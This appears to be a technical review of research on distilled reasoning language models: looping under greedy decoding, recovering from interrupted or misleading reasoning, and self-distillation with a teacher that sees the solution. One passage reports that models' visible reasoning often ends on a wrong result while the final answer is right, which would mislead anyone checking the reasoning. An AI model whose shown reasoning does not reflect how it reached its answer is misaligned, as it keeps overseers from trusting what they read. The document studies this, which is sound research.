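Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. It can occur in any learner, not just a neural network, that maximises the likelihood of its training data and can't distinguish some of the situations in that data. A student that only partly confuses those situations will hedge in the same way, but less than one that can't tell them apart at all.

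Reverse KL would not help this student either. In each situation the teacher gives the four inappropriate hard steps almost no probability, so reverse KL penalises the student heavily for guessing among them. If the teacher gives each of them 0.1%, the student that minimises average reverse KL chooses the repeating step with probability 0.94, because it is the only step to which the teacher gives non-negligible probability in every situation.

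Something similar seems to happen in real answers. One AIME 2025 problem pairs twelve letters at random into six alphabetised two-letter words and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. Solving it requires recognising, for example, that no two letters after G can form a pair. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly and then kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order.

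Pipis and colleagues cut this answer off where the final loop began and had both models continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher, QwQ-32B, in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained a useful insight. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. This resembles a test of how well a model recovers after leaving familiar text, but it covers only one problem, which they chose because the student had looped on it.

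### A maze with one hard decision

In a real model, researchers can't list all the steps available at a given point, let alone find out which ones the model confuses. Pipis and colleagues therefore built a task in which they knew every option and the teacher's exact probabilities. (They retrained the models after Taehyun Kim alerted them to a padding error in these experiments. The corrected results, from October 2026, support the same main conclusions.)

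The task uses a star graph, in which several branches lead from a central node, the root. A start node leads to the root, and the goal is the end of one branch. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and must write out a walk from start to goal. Every node except the root has only one way forward, so the only hard decision is which branch to take. Earlier research had shown that networks trained to predict the next token quickly learn the rest of the path but often fail to learn which branch to take, and guess it at random.

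The teacher's walks moved one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With five branches, this reproduces the worked example. A student that can't identify the right branch should assign probability 0.14 to each branch and 0.3 to the jump back, so under greedy decoding it should move back and forth between the start and the root.

A transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on two million such examples, behaved similarly. Its greedy accuracy was 5.48%, although picking a branch at random would give 20%. At higher temperatures the loops became much shorter, but accuracy rose only to about 20%. Because the teacher never entered a wrong branch, the student had learned to return to whichever branch it picked first, and it usually didn't recover from a wrong first guess.

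Pipis and colleagues then let the teacher explore. At the root, it took the correct branch with probability 0.5, took one of the other branches with total probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3, so the student could learn to try another branch after a failure. The student's greedy accuracy was still near zero, but its accuracy at temperature 1 reached about 72%. This is closer to how the R1 students behave. They solve many problems at the recommended temperature and fewer under greedy decoding.

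When the branches were shorter, the same network learned to identify the right one. Looping almost disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect at every temperature, even though the teacher still jumped back 30% of the time. So loops in the teacher's examples made the student loop only when the correct branch was also hard to learn.

### Mistakes that come back

Some looping answers make progress but return to the same error each time they start again. In another AIME 2025 problem, the task is to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B set up the divisibility rule correctly, but left the last digit out of one of its sums and reached a contradiction. Several times, it went back, derived the rule again and made the same mistake.

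A second version of the star-graph task isolates this pattern. The teacher picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end and, if the goal isn't there, goes back and picks at random again. The correct probabilities at the root are easy to learn, since each branch gets 20%. The trained network came close, with errors of around five percentage points.

Greedy decoding turns such small errors into large ones. If one branch has a probability of 22% and the others slightly less, it picks that branch every time. The network's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, so greedy decoding usually repeated its previous choice. Errors that changed between visits would have done little harm, because they would have led it to different branches. On average, a greedy walk entered its most visited branch almost 12 times. Only 44% of greedy walks reached the goal,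 while accuracy at the other temperatures tested was about 99%.

To test whether the network was copying its earlier choice from the text, Pipis and colleagues looked at its second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never outputs. That option also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so the ranking must come at least partly from the network's weights. They call these errors correlated over time.

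The student's errors may not be the only cause of looping here. Even a perfect student would give the five branches equal probabilities, and a decoder that always broke ties in the same way would choose the same branch forever. The teacher's policy depends on randomness, which greedy decoding removes. Pipis and colleagues solved the problem by changing the teacher so that it lowered the probability of each visited branch by 0.1 and shared the difference among the unvisited ones. After training on these walks, the student never entered the same branch twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

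Confusion and correlated errors can also combine. In a graph with ten branches, the teacher picked the correct branch half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A student that can't tell the branches apart will first guess. If it guesses wrong and comes back, it can recognise only the branch it just tried. It should give that branch 12.5%, as the teacher does, and divide the remaining 87.5% equally among the other nine, or about 9.7% each, which makes the branch that just failed its most likely choice. In the experiment, greedy accuracy was 15%, against 80% at temperature 1.

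Once a loop has started, it can strengthen itself. In both of the AIME answers described above, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in the maze by making one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. After the student had jumped back many times, it became almost certain to do so again. Jiang and colleagues found a related sign in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by comparing the probability of each token it wrote with and without the question in the prompt. The question clearly affected these probabilities before a loop but had almost no effect inside it, because the repeated text was enough to predict what came next.

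### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

Raising the temperature helps a student leave a loop, but it doesn't teach the student the correct step. In the worked example, the student gives the correct step a probability of 14% at temperature 1, while the teacher gives it 70%. Higher temperatures push the student's probability for each of the six options towards one sixth, so no temperature can raise the correct step above 17%. If every other choice leads back to the same decision, the student needs about seven attempts on average at temperature 1, while the teacher needs 1.4.

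Those extra attempts make the answers longer. In the maze with an exploring teacher, the student's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. The student also reached the length limit more often, which is why its accuracy stayed at 72% while the teacher's was nearly perfect. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop on AIME problems at high temperatures, but their answers remain substantially longer than QwQ-32B's. A score based only on final answers doesn't reflect this extra length unless the token limit is low enough to cut some answers off.

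In the version with correlated errors, however, raising the temperature nearly solves the problem. The student's probabilities were almost right to begin with, and at temperature 1 its walks were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps against 29.9). How much a high temperature conceals depends on the size of the underlying errors.

In real models, at least some of them seem large. At the point where OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on the letter problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of its continuations with a useful insight from 1 in 50 to 8 in 50, while the teacher had 32 in 50 at temperature 1. At the contradiction in the divisibility problem, the student found its way out in 21 of 50 attempts at temperature 1, and the teacher in 48. (Further into that answer, where the student had already repeated itself many times, the teacher got stuck too under greedy decoding.)

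*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a broader kind of loop, in which a model resumes from a point it has already found to be wrong. Such loops appeared in 83% of the 1.5B R1 student's failed answers to AIME 2025 problems under greedy decoding and in 48% under ordinary sampling. For the 7B student, the figures were 52% and 38%. These are shares of failed answers rather than of all answers, so they can't be compared directly with the looping rates above, but they confirm that many loops remain under ordinary sampling.

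### Is it distillation or size?

OpenThinker3-1.5B has about a twentieth as many parameters as its teacher, QwQ-32B, so comparing the two can't show whether it loops because of distillation or because of its size.

Smaller networks looped more under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues trained networks with 85 million, 14 million and 7 million parameters on identical data, using the maze with short branches. The largest never went back from the root to the start, while the middle one did so about 10 times per walk and the smallest about 53 times.

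But size doesn't explain all the differences in the table of looping rates. The 32B student of R1 looped on 37% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, looped on 4%. OpenThinker3-7B is much smaller than the R1 student but looped less. Training evidently matters too, though these models differ in their training data and length of training as well as in whether they learned from a teacher.

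DeepSeek built the 1.5B R1 student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. According to *Beyond Sharpening*, this starting model's m300 score fell 18.8 points, from 31.5% at temperature 0.6 to 12.7% under greedy decoding. The student's score fell 11.6 points. Jiang and colleagues found that both models ended about a fifth of their greedy answers in a word-for-word loop (21.3% before distillation and 22.5% after). On these figures, distillation did not make the model more sensitive to low temperature, and judging by the m300 scores, it made the model somewhat less sensitive.

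RL had a different effect on the same starting model. After Jiang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, its average greedy and sampled scores differed by at most 1.7 points. When they applied GRPO to the R1 student, the gap of 12 to 18 points remained. So the distilled model is more fragile than a model of the same size trained only with RL, but not more fragile than it was before distillation. If distillation had caused a loss of robustness, the distilled model would have to be more fragile than both.

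The sibling is also an imperfect match because it scores lower and writes much shorter answers, which give it fewer chances to get stuck. Pipis and colleagues suspect that looping comes partly from the content of reasoning data, which is full of restatements, second thoughts and fresh starts. In their tests, several models trained to follow instructions, without long reasoning, hardly looped at all. If their suspicion is right, a model could learn to loop from any source of long reasoning, including its own rollouts in RL. Phi-4-reasoning, a distilled model, looped on 43% of its greedy answers, and a version with a little additional RL looped on 45%.

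An experiment to separate size from distillation would need a large and a small base model from the same family. Researchers would train the large one with RL until it reasoned well, then use its answers to distil two students, one from each base model. If the large student looped no more than its teacher, imitation alone would not be the cause, and any additional looping in the small student would come from its size. If the large student looped far more than its teacher, size could not explain the difference. Training the small base model with RL on the same problems would show whether small reasoning models loop without distillation. Zhang and colleagues already used the large-to-large part of this design when they distilled RL-trained teachers back into their own base models. Researchers could start by running such pairs at several temperatures, which would take fairly little compute.

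### Gains measured at temperature 0

In *PROOF-Gen*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested whether a distilled model's improvement under greedy decoding persists when the temperature is raised. The tests, done at Apple, used small models that handle customer-service requests by calling software tools.

Ta and colleagues used off-policy distillation with a better supply of examples. Their teacher, GPT-4o, failed most of the training tasks. For a sample of the failures, a stronger model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote advice for that task, and GPT-4o tried again with the advice in its prompt. When it succeeded, they removed the advice and added the run to the student's training data.

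At temperature 0, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 114 held-out telecom tasks rose from 13.2% to 52.9%. A Gemma 4 model of similar size improved from 23.1% to 33.3%. Each task was run three times because the simulated customer was a language model that did not always respond the same way.

They then selected the tasks that each model had failed in all three runs before distillation and passed in at least two afterwards, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1.

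| Model | Tasks | Success at temperature 1 before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 46 | 8.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 21 | 2.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement on these tasks survived, so it was not just an accident of greedy decoding. But Ta and colleagues point out that the sets are small and that they selected the tasks after seeing where distillation helped. Every selected task had a success rate of zero before distillation and at least two thirds afterwards, at temperature 0. Some tasks will have qualified partly by luck, so the gap would probably have shrunk on a second run even at the same temperature. The fall from at least 67% to 54% therefore can't be attributed to sampling. The selection also excludes every task on which distillation made no difference or did harm. Running all 114 tasks at both temperatures, before and after distillation, would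 show whether the models had lost or gained robustness.

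## Reasoning models whose train of thought is interrupted

In the looping tests, each model wrote all of its own reasoning. In practice, other text often interrupts a model's reasoning, such as search results, program output or another model's notes. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) measured recoverability, the share of problems a model normally solves that it still solves after misleading text interrupts its reasoning. Recoverability is close to the recovery chance $r$ in the earlier example of a careful and a sloppy policy.

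### How the recoverability test works

Li and Goyal took a problem that the model had solved and cut off its written reasoning at the sentence end nearest to a chosen point. On a new line they added "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. The model then continued, and they scored only whether its final answer to the original problem was right.

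Suppose a model wrote 5,000 tokens to solve a geometry problem and 4,000 to solve a counting problem. Interrupting the geometry solution at 40% would mean keeping its first 2,000 tokens and adding the first 800 tokens of the counting solution. A model that continues from the inserted text will answer the counting problem, so nobody has to check whether that text is misleading.

The interruptions came at the very start and after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the original reasoning. All models ran with the R1 students' usual settings (temperature 0.6, a 32,000-token limit and no system prompt), so for those students the interruption is the only change from the nominal condition.

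Recoverability scores depend on the choice of problems because a model that recovers from an interruption still has to solve the original problem. The 1.5B R1 student recovered on 59% of the problems it had solved in all eight of its uninterrupted attempts, but on only 16% of those it had solved in one of the eight. Li and Goyal therefore compared the models on a shared set of 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time has only a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. Every model starts from 100% on the shared set, so the difference between two models' recoverability scores also measures how much more robustness one lost than the other.

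### Fifteen models compared

The table lists the 15 models by average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns give recoverability on the shared problems, first averaged over the five interruption points and then for interruptions at the start.

| Model | Training | Benchmarks | Recoverability | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% |
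| R1 student, 8B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 81.4% | 65.5% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | RL on the 1.5B R1 student | 54.8% | 88.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on the 1.5B R1 student | 55.3% | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | distilled from QwQ-32B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | distilled from larger Qwen3 models | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| R1 student, 7B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% |
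| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | distilled from QwQ-32B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| R1 student, 32B | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | distilled from larger Qwen3 models | 79.1% | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | distilled from larger Qwen3 models | 81.1% | 87.8% | 68.0% |
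| AM-Thinking-32B | distilled, then RL | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% |

AM-Thinking-32B has the highest benchmark score and recovers a third of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scores 59.9% on the benchmarks and almost always recovers. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. Average recoverability was 74.9% on these problems and 59.1% on programming problems, where Li and Goyal tested every model except LIMO-32B. (In a companion test called guidability, they gave models part of a correct solution to problems they could hardly ever solve alone. On the shared mathematics problems, no model then solved more than 9.2%.)

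Because each model wrote its own distractions, the models were not all tested on the same text. Li and Goyal checked whether this mattered by using distractions from five other randomly chosen models. The 1.5B R1 student's score rose from 60.6% to 68.8%, and no other score moved by more than five points. The large differences in the table therefore can't come from some models writing more distracting text than others.

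The table includes teachers for five of the distilled models. QwQ-32B taught the two OpenThinker3 models, and Qwen3-32B was one of two teachers for the three smaller Qwen3 models. All five recovered more often than their teacher in the table, on both mathematics and programming problems. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B recovered on 95.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79.7% for QwQ-32B. So distillation does not generally make a model easier to distract.

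DeepSeek-R1 was not among the 15 models, but its 32B student can again be compared with QwQ-32B, since both started from Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The student's recoverability was ten points lower. Nearly all of the difference comes from interruptions early in the reasoning, and the student did slightly better when the interruption came 60% of the way through (90.5% against 88.5%). The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

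### Why early interruptions do the most harm

Averaged over the 15 models, recoverability was 56% for interruptions at the start and 77% for those a fifth of the way in. It changed little for later interruptions. The 32B R1 student rose from 21.0% to 70.5% between the first two points.

Reasoning models usually begin by restating the problem, even though it is already in the prompt. If the interruption comes before this restatement, the reasoning contains only a restatement of the wrong problem. Li and Goyal repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original reasoning left in place. For interruptions at the start, the 32B R1 student's score rose to 74.5%, and the average over all models rose from 56% to about 85%. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B also improved, but their average scores over all five interruption points stayed below 60%.

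The restatement may not account for all of this gain. The 1.5B R1 student also improved from 66% to 94% when the interruption came a fifth of the way in, even though the original test should already have kept the opening at that point. Something else about the repeated test may have made recovery easier.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, had earlier taken students distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and inserted text at the start of their reasoning. When asked directly, the larger students could tell almost perfectly that a passage dealt with a different question, yet they often continued the same passage when it appeared in their own reasoning. When the inserted passage was short and irrelevant, the smallest student scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

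Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B student's failures and found that in 28 the model had continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29 of the 30, the model reconsidered at some point, but only to check its steps within the wrong problem. Larger models also did worse than smaller ones in EXAONE Deep, a family trained with RL, so this weakness is not specific to distillation.

In Li and Goyal's results, the effect of model size depends on the interruption point. The 32B R1 student did worse than the 7B one when interrupted at the start of its reasoning (21.0% against 48.5%) but better when interrupted 60% of the way through (90.5% against 82.5%). This may partly explain why small students outperform large teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B leads QwQ-32B by 36 points at the start but only 6 at 80%.

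Model size helps when the text to be continued is correct. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "prefix recovery" for how often a model can finish a correct solution after seeing part of it. Prefix recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 91.9% for one with 4 billion.

### A weakness inherited from correct solutions

The 15 models differ in starting model, data and training method, so we can't tell from the table why some recover and others don't. Li and Goyal therefore trained their own students from three teachers, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The teachers' benchmark scores are within about two points of each other, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers less than half as often as the other two.

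The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Li and Goyal trained each with five passes of SFT on one teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions that reached the correct answer. They tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

Students had similar benchmark scores whichever teacher they had learned from, but from training step 300 onwards, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others. Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap at every checkpoint.

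It is surprising that the students picked up this weakness, because they had never seen how their teachers react to an interruption. The distillation loss gives no weight to prefixes missing from the training data, and a correct solution doesn't normally contain a passage about another problem. Yet the differences between the students mirrored the differences between their teachers. Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness must lie in the style of the reasoning, since the solutions were correct.

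One possible factor is how often a teacher expresses doubt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that models typically respond to inserted text with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". They also had another language model paraphrase the reasoning so far. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change they tried, even though it preserved the content.

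If models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, a student trained on confident solutions might learn to express doubt too rarely. An easy first test of this explanation would be to count the phrases expressing doubt in the three teachers' solutions.

The experiment is well controlled, because students of each size had the same starting weights and training procedure. It shows that a developer who chooses AM-Thinking-32B over QwQ-32B as the teacher gets a less robust student with the same benchmark score. But because the experiment compares teachers with one another, it does not show that distillation lowers recoverability in general.

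### Reinforcement learning as a repair

Li and Goyal then tried to repair the 1.5B and 3B students of AM-Thinking-32B by training them with GRPO on mathematics problems. They started from step 400, when further SFT had stopped helping. Benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points and recoverability by 15.3 to 28.9 points. This closed the gap with the students of the other two teachers.

They suggest that SFT on successful solutions teaches the student only what correct reasoning looks like. In RL, the student writes its own attempts, some of which go wrong, and earns a reward when it recovers and reaches the right answer. They leave this explanation for others to test.

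The released models can be compared in the same way. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both the 1.5B R1 student after further RL. Their recoverability on mathematics problems is 22 and 27 points higher than the student's, while their benchmark scores are only 7 to 8 points higher. On programming problems, recoverability rose from 40.6% to 65.1% for DeepScaleR and 74.6% for DeepMath, although their RL used mathematics datasets. AM-Thinking-32B is a counterexample, because it also had RL after distillation but recovers only a third of the time.

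Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, found that ordinary RL can even make a model worse at recovering from mistakes. They too trained the 1.5B R1 student. In one version, they used problems that it solved about half the time. In others, they started each attempt with the first part of a wrong solution the student had written, so it had to recover from the mistake to earn the reward.

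They then gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions to 131 problems from MATH-500 and let it continue.

| RL added to the 1.5B R1 student | Average on five benchmarks | Accuracy without a wrong start | Accuracy after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 50.3% | 38.3% |
| Ordinary RL, medium-difficulty problems | 44.0% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| RL from wrong starts, length chosen per problem | 44.5% | 53.4% | 46.9% |
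| RL from wrong starts, always half the solution | 44.3% | 52.9% | 49.6% |

Ordinary RL raised the benchmark average by 3.4 points, but it also increased the accuracy the model lost after a wrong start from 12.0 points to 16.9. The two versions trained with RL from wrong starts lost 6.5 and 3.3 points. All three RL-trained versions have nearly the same benchmark average, so a developer who looked only at that score could easily pick the least robust one.

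This result doesn't directly contradict Li and Goyal's. A flawed attempt at the right problem is harder to recognise as misleading than a passage about a different problem, and RL may help with one but not the other. The training problems also differed.

Learning to abandon wrong starts can also make a model discard correct ones too readily. When Kim and colleagues instead supplied the first 30% of a correct solution, accuracy rose by 20 points before the additional training but by only 12 after RL from wrong starts.

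*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support for training on wrong starts. The experiments used Qwen3 base models rather than distilled students, and took the wrong starts from a weaker model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.2% on five benchmarks, against 39.6% with ordinary GRPO. Starting from the weaker model's correct solutions instead lowered the average to 36.6%, so the benefit came from the errors and not merely from starting partway through a solution. However, these are ordinary benchmark scores and don't measure recovery.

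### Small filtered datasets

LIMO-32B has the lowest recoverability of the 15 models. Its developers wanted to show that a few hundred carefully chosen examples are enough to teach a model to reason, and its benchmark score of 67.3% seems to support this. Li and Goyal asked whether such a small dataset necessarily makes a model easy to distract.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on four datasets. One held about 8,000 solutions by QwQ-32B, another was the LIMO dataset, and a third combined the two. The last had 600 hard problems with long solutions, chosen on the same principle as LIMO.

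With the small datasets, recoverability varied widely and wasn't always low, even between checkpoints of the same training run with similar benchmark scores. With the two larger datasets, checkpoints with the same benchmark score had nearly the same recoverability.

Developers often choose which checkpoint to release by its benchmark score, which leaves recoverability largely to chance when the dataset is small. So LIMO-32B's 29.3% may be due as much to the checkpoint its developers released as to their method. This is less of a problem for the comparison of the three teachers, because it used the 8,000-problem set and the gap persisted over many checkpoints.

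### Shorter interruptions

The results of von Recum and colleagues look far more reassuring. Besides paraphrasing, they tried six changes to a model's reasoning, including inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a train of thought on another topic. They tested nine models, most of them distilled from R1, on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly.

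In their hardest test, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into solutions to logic problems and let the model write one paragraph between insertions. The table shows the accuracy of five models distilled from R1 and of QwQ-32B.

| Model | After one wrong step | After five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1 student, 7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1 student, 8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
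| R1 student, 14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1 student, 32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The smallest student is clearly fragile, but the 32B student is only slightly behind QwQ-32B. The same 32B student recovered on 69.8% of problems in Li and Goyal's test.

Much of this difference arises because the studies interrupted the models differently. Apart from the paraphrases, von Recum and colleagues altered only one step, whereas Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a solution. Von Recum and colleagues also never intervened before about 10% of the reasoning, by which time a model has normally restated the problem, while Li and Goyal found the worst failures at the very start.

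The two studies agree better where their conditions are most alike. For the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also measured the effect of adding the word "Wait" directly after the inserted text. When they inserted an unrelated train of thought about 10% of the way into the reasoning, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which a model recovered in most of its attempts by 20.5 points, averaged over the models. That average share must therefore have been below 80% without the added word. For the other changes at that point, the gain was at most about 3 points. After an unrelated train of thought, the models often seem able to return to the problem, but they don't always reconsider without a prompt.

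Neither study's scores measure how a model recovered. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors at the start of the reasoning of three R1 students with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On simple word problems, the students openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, the visible reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right, so someone reading the reasoning to check on the model would have been misled.

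Recovery can also take many more tokens, which matters when the token limit is tight. After von Recum and colleagues inserted a Wikipedia paragraph, the 1.5B R1 student's reasoning became more than seven times as long on average, not counting the inserted text. The reasoning of the 32B student and QwQ-32B became about 2.6 times as long.

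## Self-distillation from a teacher that sees the solution

Distillation normally needs a teacher that is better than the student. Self-distillation creates one by giving a copy of the student extra information, usually the correct solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, describes this as replacing a gap in ability with a gap in information.

A student model might be given only the Countdown problem of making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, and begin its answer with 8 × (3 + 1). The teacher is the same network with the solution, 8 × 3 × (2 − 1), added to its prompt. As in other on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores it. After "8 ×" the teacher assigns a high probability to "3", so the student learns to open a bracket there less often.

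The loss is the usual one, except that the teacher's probabilities become $\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<n})$, where $\pi$ is the model itself and $c$ is the extra information, which is missing from the student's prompt. Training treats these probabilities as a fixed target. In the off-policy version, the model writes whole answers with the solution in its prompt, and SFT then trains it to produce the same answers without the solution.

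### How the solution changes the reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measure how much the extra information reveals by how far it reduces uncertainty about the correct response $y^*$:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. If a problem has eight equally likely responses, the entropy is 3 bits. A hint that rules out six of them lowers the entropy to 1 bit, so the hint reveals 2 bits.

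They gave the 7B R1 student 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts, and varied what other information it received. They counted how often its answers used ten words that usually express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

| Shown with the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
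| The solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote while seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers contain fewer words expressing doubt, but the rate of these words also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

Kim and colleagues use the measure only to rank the conditions and never estimate the information in bits. It is mathematically guaranteed only that the full solution reveals at least as much as either partial version. The solution without its reasoning raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but hardly shortened the responses. Much of the shortening may therefore come from having a finished line of reasoning to follow, rather than from knowing the answer.

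### Training on 800 correct answers

To test whether this change of style matters, Kim and colleagues had the same model write two sets of 800 correct answers, one without help and one with the full solution in view. They then trained a copy of the model on each set with SFT.

| 7B R1 student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
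| After training on unguided answers | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| After training on solution-guided answers | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Training on the unguided answers made little difference to the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, while training on the solution-guided ones cut it by more than half. Every training answer was correct, so a filter that checks only final answers would have accepted both sets. The experiment can't isolate the effect of doubt, because the unguided answers were also about six times as long (12,000 tokens against 2,000). The model trained on solution-guided answers may have lost accuracy because it learned to stop early.

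### Equal training scores, unequal results on new problems

Kim and colleagues next compared GRPO with SDPO, an on-policy self-distillation algorithm from another group. They trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024 and the easier AMC 2023.

For the 7B R1 student, GRPO raised AIME accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation from the full solution removed about 40% of the model's starting accuracy. A developer would have noticed the damage in this case, because the score on the training problems also dropped sharply and never caught up with GRPO's.

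Training scores were more misleading in the run with Qwen3-8B, which used the model's thinking mode, a long stage of reasoning before the answer. When the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning, self-distillation and GRPO reached comparable scores on the training problems. On AIME 2024, however, the GRPO model stayed near its starting accuracy, while the self-distilled model fell below its starting accuracy and kept falling as training went on.

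Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a loss that doesn't show up in the usual score. The self-distilled model did worse on new problems than both its earlier self and a model trained on the same problems without distillation. Both comparisons are needed to attribute the loss to distillation. The two training runs weren't perfectly matched, because SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate. In a separate test, lowering SDPO's rate to GRPO's slowed the decline, but the model eventually behaved the same way.

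The rollout conditions also changed between training and testing. Training used a sampling temperature of 1 and a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer, while testing used 0.6 and 38,912. The run therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from the new problems and how much from the new settings.

The self-distilled R1 student failed one AIME 2024 problem by ignoring a condition it had already derived. The task was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read the same way, add up to 99. The student derived that each column's digits must sum to 9 and the top row's digits to 8. It then used only the first condition, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The GRPO version rechecked its conditions several times and found the correct answer, 45.

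### Losses that appear only with a long token limit

The token limit can determine whether a test detects the damage. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models on their own answers, cut off at 4,096 tokens. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself that saw the full solution. With a test limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models generally matched or beat the originals. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they matched the originals or fell behind. At the longest limit, all five models averaged 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points lower on three mathematics contests than before training.

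The students write shorter answers, so more answers finish within a tight token limit, but the students gain less from a higher limit. A developer who tests at 8,000 tokens could therefore report an improvement in a model that has become worse for users who allow more tokens.

Kaur and colleagues tested whether the short training answers explain this by training the smallest student in three ways with the same cut-off.

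| Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy at the longest limit |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% |
| Taught by Qwen3-8B, which saw only the problem | 39.2% |
| Taught by Qwen3-8B, which also saw the solution | 35.0% |
| Taught by its own copy, which saw the solution | 30.8% |

Showing the solution to the larger teacher turned a 2-point gain into a loss of about 2 points, so the cut-off can't fully explain the loss. Across the five models, teachers that saw only the final answer did less damage than those that saw the full solution.

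### Why chemistry improved and mathematics fell

The SDPO paper had reported higher accuracy than GRPO in chemistry and programming, with shorter answers and fewer expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the number of different kinds of problem a model has to handle.

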